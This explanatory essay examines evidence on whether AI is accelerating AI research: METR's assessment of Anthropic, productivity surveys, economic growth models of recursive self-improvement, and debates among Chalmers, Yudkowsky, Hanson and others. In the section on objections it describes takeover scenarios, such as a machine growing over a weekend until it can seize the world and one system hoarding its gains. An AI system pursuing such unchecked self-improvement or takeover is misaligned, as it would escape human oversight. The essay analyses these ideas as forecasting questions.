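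Scores on this task come from timing the code, and every model starts from the same code, so the comparison between models is fairly sound. But the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a measure of how much real training would speed up. Engineers have usually already removed much of the waste from the code for large training runs. AlphaEvolve, for example, cut Gemini's training time by only 1 percent.

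### Randomized trials and finished work

The most reliable way to measure the effect of AI help is to assign it at random. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had experienced open-source developers do some tasks with AI and others without, chosen at random. According to Thomas Kwa (2026), who works at METR, the developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them about 20 percent slower on average.

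Models have improved greatly since then, and Kwa attributes part of the developers' mistake to inexperience with AI tools, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the effect of AI tools in 2026. The trial is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed-up, which companies still collect.

METR later found that it couldn't run another randomized trial because developers preferred to use AI. Survey participants reported a speed-up of about 2 times. The developers' reluctance to work without AI suggests that the tools had become useful, but it doesn't measure how useful. It would also distort a trial, because the people who benefit most would be the most likely to refuse to take part.

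Outside the AI companies, activity has grown more than finished work. He and colleagues (2026) found that pull requests, sets of changes that programmers submit for review, had risen to 2.09 times their baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. A release also requires testing, review and decisions about what to build, and writing code faster doesn't automatically speed these up.

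In research, too, agents can do the work without producing a good result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, including writing code and running experiments, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail.

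People's attention is one of the main bottlenecks at Anthropic too. In October, the company published a study of its staff. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs*, the agents that employees directed worked six times as many hours as the employees did, but spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 percent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. On some teams, reading everything Claude produced in these sessions could take more than half the working week, according to iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026).

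### From lines of code to research speed

Kwa used a standard formula from economics to estimate what an eightfold increase in code implies for research:

U = M^β

Here M is the increase in code, β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI, and U is the increase in everything a researcher gets done. The formula assumes that AI doesn't help with the rest of the job. Kwa took β to be one half, so U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

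Research also needs chips for experiments, and extra work by researchers can't fully replace them. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that the speed of research depends on researchers' output raised to the power 0.55 and computing power raised to 0.45. With the same chips, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive would make research only about 1.8 times as fast. To double its speed, they would need to be 3.5 times as productive.

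| Quantity | Calculation | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | Anthropic's count | 8 times |
| Output per researcher | 8^0.5 | 2.8 times |
| Speed of research with the same chips | 2.8^0.55 | 1.8 times |
| The same, if AI's code is 1.83 times as long as a person's | (8/1.83)^0.5, then ^0.55 | 1.5 times |

The factor in the last row comes from METR's 2025 trial, in which developers added more lines of code when they could use AI. It is very uncertain, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57, and is based on only ten developers. But the table shows how developers can produce eight times as much code while the speed of research increases by much less than a factor of two. In April 2026, Anthropic said in its system card for Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's tests and risks, that the acceleration due to AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling.

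Kwa's best guess was that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though some of his colleagues at METR disagreed. The true figure could be lower if much of the new code is barely useful, or if researchers write more of it because coding has become fun. It could be higher if AI also helps with other work. For example, if other tasks went 1.3 times as fast, the formula's result would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

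A common objection is that coding isn't the real bottleneck. In the extreme case, research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, so extra code is useless without more of everything else. Researchers who spent half their time coding could then at most double their other work, even if coding took no time, so they could use only twice as much code. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much, which rules out the extreme case if the extra code is useful. Kwa also tried less extreme assumptions about how well coding can substitute for other work, and the result stayed between 2.75 and 2.91.

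That stability depends on the increase being close to eightfold. For the newer figure, a 45-fold increase, the same formulas give a 6.7-fold increase in researcher productivity and a 2.8-fold increase in research speed. The newer figure is less informative because these results depend much more on how well coding can substitute for other work.

### How fast Anthropic's models improve

Anthropic still found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz puts the estimate in that model's system card at 1.5 times or more in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The estimate in Haiku 5.5's system card was 1.7 times.

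On 5 November, METR published the most thorough outside investigation so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For 11 weeks, a small team reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, as well as data on training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic measures its models with its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR found that scores on that index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, it estimated the pace at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times.

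METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. This matters because a single very large training run can look like a lasting change of pace. Benjamin Todd had already raised that possibility in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to accelerate progress much.

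METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If progress went from 1 to 2 units per year, AI would account for 0.8 of the added unit, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. Applying the same 80 percent to METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times gives 1.2 to 2.6 times. METR's result is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in September that AI had not yet caused a sustained doubling.

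However, the old pace already included some help from AI. If AI had made research 10 percent faster during the earlier period, the total speed-up compared with no AI would be 1.1 times 1.8, or about 2. The evidence isn't precise enough to tell 1.8 from 2.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that to meet it, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation must be a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the assessment, believes Anthropic has already met it.

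The choice of baseline could change that conclusion. METR compared the new pace with an average over 19 months and warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI had found that progress sped up earlier on three of four measures of AI capability. This seemed to come from reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering and whose scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Suppose a company's models improved twice as fast in the second half of the baseline period as in the first. If they continued at the later rate, progress would appear to have sped up by a third compared with the baseline average, even with no additional help from AI.

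*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic may have sped up more than its competitors, or part of its gain may have come from catching up with them. The benchmark tasks mostly have clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower. Calculating a growth rate on the index also requires assuming that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down.

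Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models can still argue that the trend is unchanged apart from a jump at Mythos, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Even so, the assessment strengthens the evidence for a real speed-up. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's central estimate is well above that.

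### Errors to look for

The most common error is to count an input as an output. In its filing, Anthropic values its internal use of Claude at the prices customers pay, and this value grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. The figure measures how much staff used Claude, not what they achieved with it. OpenAI's count of experiments per researcher, which reached a record in August, has a similar problem, since an experiment can fail or repeat an old result. OpenAI notes that its researchers also had far more computing power than in 2025.

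Self-ratings of productivity need particular caution. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they could without AI. In informal polls in October, users of the company's most capable internal model put the gain at around 12 times on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and an individual's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had similarly criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

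Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but another copy of Claude decided what counted as success. The trend could still be informative if the rater stayed equally strict over that period.

Some claims of speedup have no suitable baseline. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic gives the fixes as an example of work that wouldn't have happened without Claude. The company gained the value of the fixes, which may be much less than the value an engineer would have produced in four years of more important work.

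The choice of cases can also make a comparison unfair. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had sent a session with Claude in an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude judge that could see how the session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. In the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

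## Testing whether growth and self-improvement add up to outpacing humans

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before doesn't show whether the pace will keep rising. A company can speed up once and then stay at the new speed. The five-step argument's conclusion, that AI will pass people soon after matching them, is much more likely if each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner. Whether that happens depends on how much faster the researchers get, how much harder the remaining problems become, and how much of the work has to wait for something else.

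### Yudkowsky's series and Chalmers's premise

The simplest version of the argument is a sum. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes it from an article that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work by computer designers. Once AI systems as capable as those designers take over, the first doubling takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one year, the next in six months, and so on:

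2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physics would eventually stop the process, but Chalmers thought human thinking was probably nowhere near the physical limits. Yudkowsky later marked the article as obsolete and dropped the argument from hardware trends.

The series leaves out the time designers spend waiting. If making and installing the new chips took six months each time, however fast the designers thought, ten doublings would take nine years instead of four, and no doubling would take less than six months. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this kind of delay in a model of AI development, as the time between an improvement in capability and the resulting increase in research productivity. The series also assumes that the tenth doubling takes no more work than the first.

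Good's argument was about intelligence, which isn't the same as speed. Chalmers set it out as a chain of machines in which people build the first and each one designs a slightly more intelligent successor.

This chain depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine can design a successor that is 10 percent more intelligent, the 49th generation will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains are instead 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, the total gain will never exceed about 22 percent. Every machine in both sequences designs a better one, so an explosion doesn't follow from Good's observation that better machines could design better machines.

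Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but found the thesis plausible. He pointed out that a fairly small advantage in ability seems to have let Alan Turing design a computer, while an average person designs nothing important. The example shows that design ability can vary a lot between people, but not that the next increase in ability would bring an equally large gain.

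The thesis also requires a scale on which "10 percent more intelligent" means something. Chalmers acknowledged that changing the scale, for example to a logarithmic one, can make the argument fail. He therefore offered a version that doesn't rely on general intelligence and needs only some ability that improves itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. If the link is weak, AI systems could become extraordinary programmers without becoming much better at science or politics.

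### A growth model that data can test

Economists study the same feedback with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI software, it says:

growth rate of A = k × E^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is software efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing to reach the same capability. E is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is usually below 1 because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

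As long as people do the research, E grows only if companies hire more of them or buy more equipment. If AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. This assumes that software that reduces the compute needed to train models also reduces the compute needed to run them. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises over time only if the ratio r = λ/β, known as the returns to software research, exceeds 1. This ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

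Each doubling of A multiplies the time needed for the next by 2^(β−λ). With β = 0.5, the results are:

| λ | r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 7.5 years |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 years |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.07 | 13.9 years |

Yudkowsky's series is the same model with λ = 1 and β = 0, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. Setting β = 0 means problems never get harder.

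Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that values of r above 1 could produce extremely rapid growth, while values below 1 mean that progress gradually slows. In the table, though, the difference builds up slowly. At r = 1.2, software has to become about a thousand times as efficient before the pace of progress doubles.

### Estimating r from past progress

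During a period of steady progress, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. Researchers can therefore estimate r from historical data, before AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that research effort roughly tripled each year, because the staff of leading AI companies and the supply of chips each grew by about that much. They also assume that software efficiency tripled each year, which gives r = 1, exactly on the boundary.

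Other estimates of software progress give very different results. The rate of three times per year comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A 2025 estimate by Parker Whitfill and colleagues covers the whole process of making a model, as does one that Ho published in 2026. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the rate in pretraining depends on the size of the training run. If research effort tripled each year, these rates imply:

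| Estimate of software progress | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, the largest training runs | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| Ho, 2026 | 10 times | 2.1 |

The growth in research effort is uncertain too. If effort had only doubled each year, every value of r in the table would be 1.6 times as high.

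These rates are hard to measure because nobody observes software progress directly. Researchers estimate how much more capable models have become, subtract what larger training runs would explain, and attribute the rest to software. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. The estimates also depend on what counts as progress. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has suggested that the computing needed to match an older model, a measure of "catch-up" progress, might fall by a factor of as much as 60 per year.

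Forethought researchers Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden allowed for this uncertainty in 2025 by using a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a central estimate of 1.2. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill reviewed earlier estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They found a substantial probability that r was above 1 in all three fields, but the data were weak. They concluded that experiments would settle more than further analysis of the same historical data.

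Gundlach found that some changes to a network's design save little computing in a small training run but a great deal in a large one, so part of the measured progress may have happened because companies kept making their runs larger. That part might stop if the hardware stopped growing, as the model with AI researchers assumes. Better measurements of the overall rate wouldn't solve this problem. Cunningham and colleagues suggest in reply that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were working at large scale. Researchers with a fixed amount of hardware would have a reason to look for different methods, as university laboratories already do.

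Better training data may also account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress, according to Epoch AI. AI systems can filter text and build practice tasks, so they could speed up some data improvements. But filtering existing text may bring only a one-time gain, and thinking faster doesn't produce new measurements or records of undocumented work.

### Work that faster thinking can't speed up

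The model treats research effort as a single quantity, but research consists of many tasks, and AI may speed up some far more than others. If AI does 80 percent of the work 50 times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the total time falls to 0.2 + 0.8/50 = 0.216 of what it was, so the job goes 4.6 times faster. Even if the AI's part took no time, the job would go only 5 times faster.

That limit assumes a fixed recipe in which extra work on one task can't make up for too little work on another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a more general ceiling on research capacity with unlimited computing:

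ceiling = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here L is the capacity of the human researchers alone, and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. At σ = 0, more of one can't make up for less of another at all. With α = 0.8, the ceiling is the same fivefold gain as before at σ = 0, and 25 times the human capacity at σ = 0.5. If AI could do 99 percent of the tasks, those ceilings would be 100 and 10,000 times the human capacity.

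The tasks left to people can therefore hold back research for a long time, as Chollet expected of bottlenecks in general, but the limit on its speed rises as AI learns to do more of them. This limit disappears when AI can do them all. AI researchers will still need experiments to find out whether their ideas work.

### Whether computing limits research

In this model, chips run both the AI researchers and the experiments those researchers design. Better software lets the same chips run more researchers, but it may not let them run enough experiments to keep those researchers busy.

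Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this to the growth model. If σ between researchers and computing is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing and designing experiments better, and the condition for explosive growth is still r > 1. If σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling however many AI researchers there are. Growth could then accelerate only if each improvement made the next easier to find. In that case, a constant number of human researchers would already be enough to start an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

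At exactly σ = 1, a shortage of chips weakens the feedback without capping it. Greenblatt, for example, suggests that research speed depends on researchers' output to the power 0.55. If so, doubling software efficiency on fixed chips raises research effort by a factor of only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling then takes about 12 percent longer than the last, even though r is 1.2. Progress would accelerate only if r exceeded 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Of the estimates of software progress above, only Ho's tenfold rate would meet that condition.

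Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If the companies responded by using much more computing per employee, that would suggest computing can replace researchers. This analysis gave σ = 2.58, which means a shortage of computing wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion.

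They then changed one assumption. Useful experiments may have to grow as models do, so they counted how many training runs of the latest size a company's research chips could perform. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate of σ from the same data was now −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

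The data are too weak to decide between these answers. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and the staff figures don't separate researchers from other employees. Whitfill and Wu also had no record of research computing for most companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's research computing in 2024 was nine times its training computing. This error could affect the results only if the true ratio changed over time. The optimistic result isn't stable either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the critical value of 1.

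Forethought replies that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could speed up as the software improves. This is convincing for experiments of a fixed size. If software becomes ten times as efficient, a company can repeat last year's experiment ten times as often. But if each experiment must resemble the newest model, a company that uses the gain to build a more capable model will also need larger experiments, so it can't use the same gain to run them more often.

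The disagreement is therefore largely about how well small experiments predict large ones. If a run at a thousandth of full size were a reliable guide, a company could do a thousand times as many experiments with the same computing power. Developers already rely on small runs to some extent. To loosen the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small runs, because a constant advantage would raise the number of experiments only once.

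### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues made the most direct attempt to check whether the feedback is already strong enough. They call the result they are looking for a self-sustaining acceleration: AI progress that keeps getting faster without more staff or chips. They follow one improvement around the loop and multiply the strengths of its three links:

1. More research effort improves the software. This is r, which they set at 1.
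2. Better software makes models more capable. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, each doubling of training computing has gone with a gain of about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect.
3. More capable models add to research effort. Nobody has measured this link well, so they calculated how strong it would have to be.

To keep software growing at a constant rate, each point gained on the index has to increase research effort by about 15 percent, which means a 4.5-point gain doubles it. If each point adds more than that, growth accelerates. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive to keep growth constant.

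For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI gave researchers no advantage at the start and made them four times as productive at the end, as staff estimated in Anthropic's survey about Mythos Preview. That works out to about 9 percent per point, well short of 15 percent. They thought a fourfold gain was very likely too high, and a twofold gain would be only about 4 percent per point.

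They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger. The estimate is an average over more than a year, so it could hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 points and none from the first 8, the recent figure would be 19 percent per point, above the threshold.

The threshold depends on the rate of software progress, which is disputed. If efficiency grows tenfold each year instead of threefold, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, so the 9 percent estimate would exceed it. The threshold could also be higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing much faster than it used to and software progress isn't, r is lower than history suggests. The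 calculation is useful mainly because it identifies what companies would have to measure. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the growth of their software efficiency and how they divide spending among staff, experiments and AI researchers.

Companies can spend the income from better models on more chips and data, which adds to the feedback. At 9 percent per point, the software loop has about 0.6 of the strength needed to start an acceleration. In the model, an acceleration could begin if the spending loops contributed the other 0.4, but nobody has estimated how much they contribute. They also work more slowly than the software loop, because they depend on construction and investors as well as research.

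Even a real acceleration might not last. Suppose training has two parts that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part a thousand times as efficient would cut the total cost by only about half. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts because AI is better at tasks with quick, reliable tests, such as making code run faster, than at judging a new network design.

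METR saw something similar in an experiment on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. AI agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed, but their returns fell off much more slowly. The agents' results came from a single run on one well-studied problem, so they are weak evidence about AI research as a whole.

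### Objections to a sudden takeover of progress

The economist Robin Hanson debated the argument with Yudkowsky in 2008. As Hanson recalls in *When Is “Soon”?*, they agreed that machine intelligence was coming and would matter a great deal, but Yudkowsky favoured scenarios in which it develops in one place. His example was a harmless-looking machine in a basement that grows over a weekend until it can take over the world. Hanson objected that progress normally comes from many small improvements by many contributors who copy, buy and build on each other's work, so a single project would have to outdo all of them together.

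Yudkowsky replied that a system which improves its own ability to improve could keep its gains to itself, since its competitors might have designs that couldn't use them. How long it would have to do this to outpace everyone else depends on where it starts. Suppose one company produces a tenth of the world's AI research and doubles its output every six months, while the rest of the world doubles its output every year. The company would pass all the others combined after a little over three years. If the others could copy its methods within a year, it might never pass them.

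Current conditions fit Hanson's picture fairly well. Several companies have models of similar ability, and OpenAI, the largest user, had only about a tenth of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025. But companies now do much of their work with unreleased models, which makes copying harder. Hanson's objection also applies only to one system or company outpacing the rest. An industry that shares its improvements could still accelerate as a whole.

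The philosopher David Thorstad argues that ideas get harder to find, so claims of sustained acceleration need much better evidence than their supporters have offered. In a standard example, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chip density took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

This is good evidence that β is above zero, which counts against the simplest version of the argument, but it isn't evidence that r is below 1. Over those four decades, chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled about four times. That suggests an r of around 5 for chips, although increased spending on factories also contributed. Ideas can therefore get much harder to find in a field where r is still well above 1. Thorstad has a stronger point when he asks for evidence that r is also above 1 in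 AI research, because estimates for AI software fall on both sides of 1.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI on LessWrong, objects that evolution has brought the brain close to the practical limits of energy efficiency, so an AI system couldn't redesign its hardware to get vastly more thought from each watt. Critics dispute how close the brain is to those limits. Merkle's figure for the energy needed to move an impulse is vastly above the minimum for erasing a bit, but sending a reliable signal over a distance may require far more than that minimum.

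Even if Cannell is right, his objection limits how efficient AI can be, not how large it can grow. The computing equipment at the Colossus 2 data centre can draw as much power as 47 million brains, so at the brain's efficiency it could do about as much thinking as those brains. There may also be room for better software, since current models learn from thousands of times as much text as a person hears. The objection is stronger against a sudden intelligence explosion on fixed hardware. If a better design can't save much energy, further growth has to come from new power stations and chips, which take years to build.

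Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was a lack of motivation. People could decide not to build more intelligent systems or prevent others from doing so, and the AI systems might not want to create successors. Local opposition already affects the supply of computing. Cunningham and colleagues note that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026. These cancellations are far from a decision to stop AI development, but people's choices can't be predicted from r.

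### Passing one person, all people, or everyone at once

Writers often use "outpacing humans" for several conclusions that each require different evidence. AI could become better than one person, better than all people working together, or it could do either of these suddenly.

An AI system can outpace one person without improving itself. People can build a better model through ordinary research, and many copies of a model can already finish some projects faster than one person could, as the translation of Bun showed. Whether a system outpaces a person also depends on the task, since one that is better than any individual at programming may still be worse than most people at deciding which program is worth writing.

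Passing all people together is much harder, because people specialise, check each other's work and use tools, including AI, but it still doesn't require acceleration. If AI systems produced 1 percent as much research as humanity and their output doubled every year, they would match humanity's present output in under seven years. Steady growth in hardware and software could be enough if no essential part of the work still depended on people. If some part did, people and AI together might produce an enormous amount without AI being able to replace humanity.

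Whether the change is sudden depends on both r and how fast research is going when AI takes it over. The next table shows how long software would take to become a thousand times as efficient, which is about ten doublings. At the recent rate of tripling every year, the first doubling takes 7.6 months. In the lower row, AI researchers start out ten times as fast.

| Starting pace | r = 0.8 | r = 1.2 |
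|---|---|---|
| The recent rate | 8.8 years | 4.7 years |
| Ten times the recent rate | 10.5 months | 5.7 months |

In this example, the starting pace matters more than whether r is above or below 1. With a large enough initial speed-up, even a feedback loop that is already slowing down could produce a thousandfold gain within a year. If the relationship that Cunningham and colleagues use holds that far, that gain would add about 45 points on Epoch AI's index, nearly three times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8.

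Delays could prevent the fastest of these outcomes. If every two doublings required a new model, and training and testing each model took three months, ten doublings would take at least 15 months whatever the value of r. Shortages of chips for experiments and any decisions that people kept for themselves would add to that time.

Claims that AI will "suddenly" outpace humans should also specify how fast. Hanson noted that Chalmers wrote of superintelligence arriving "within centuries", which is far slower than a takeoff over a weekend. In 2025, Davidson and Houlden used a more useful measure, the number of years of progress at the recent pace that would happen in a single year. They estimated that if AI automated AI research, there was about a 60 percent chance that software improvements would produce more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than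 ten. In a METR survey from the same year, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that the growth of effective compute, which combines hardware and software, would become three times as fast by 2029. Forecasters with a strong record on other questions put the chance at 8 percent.
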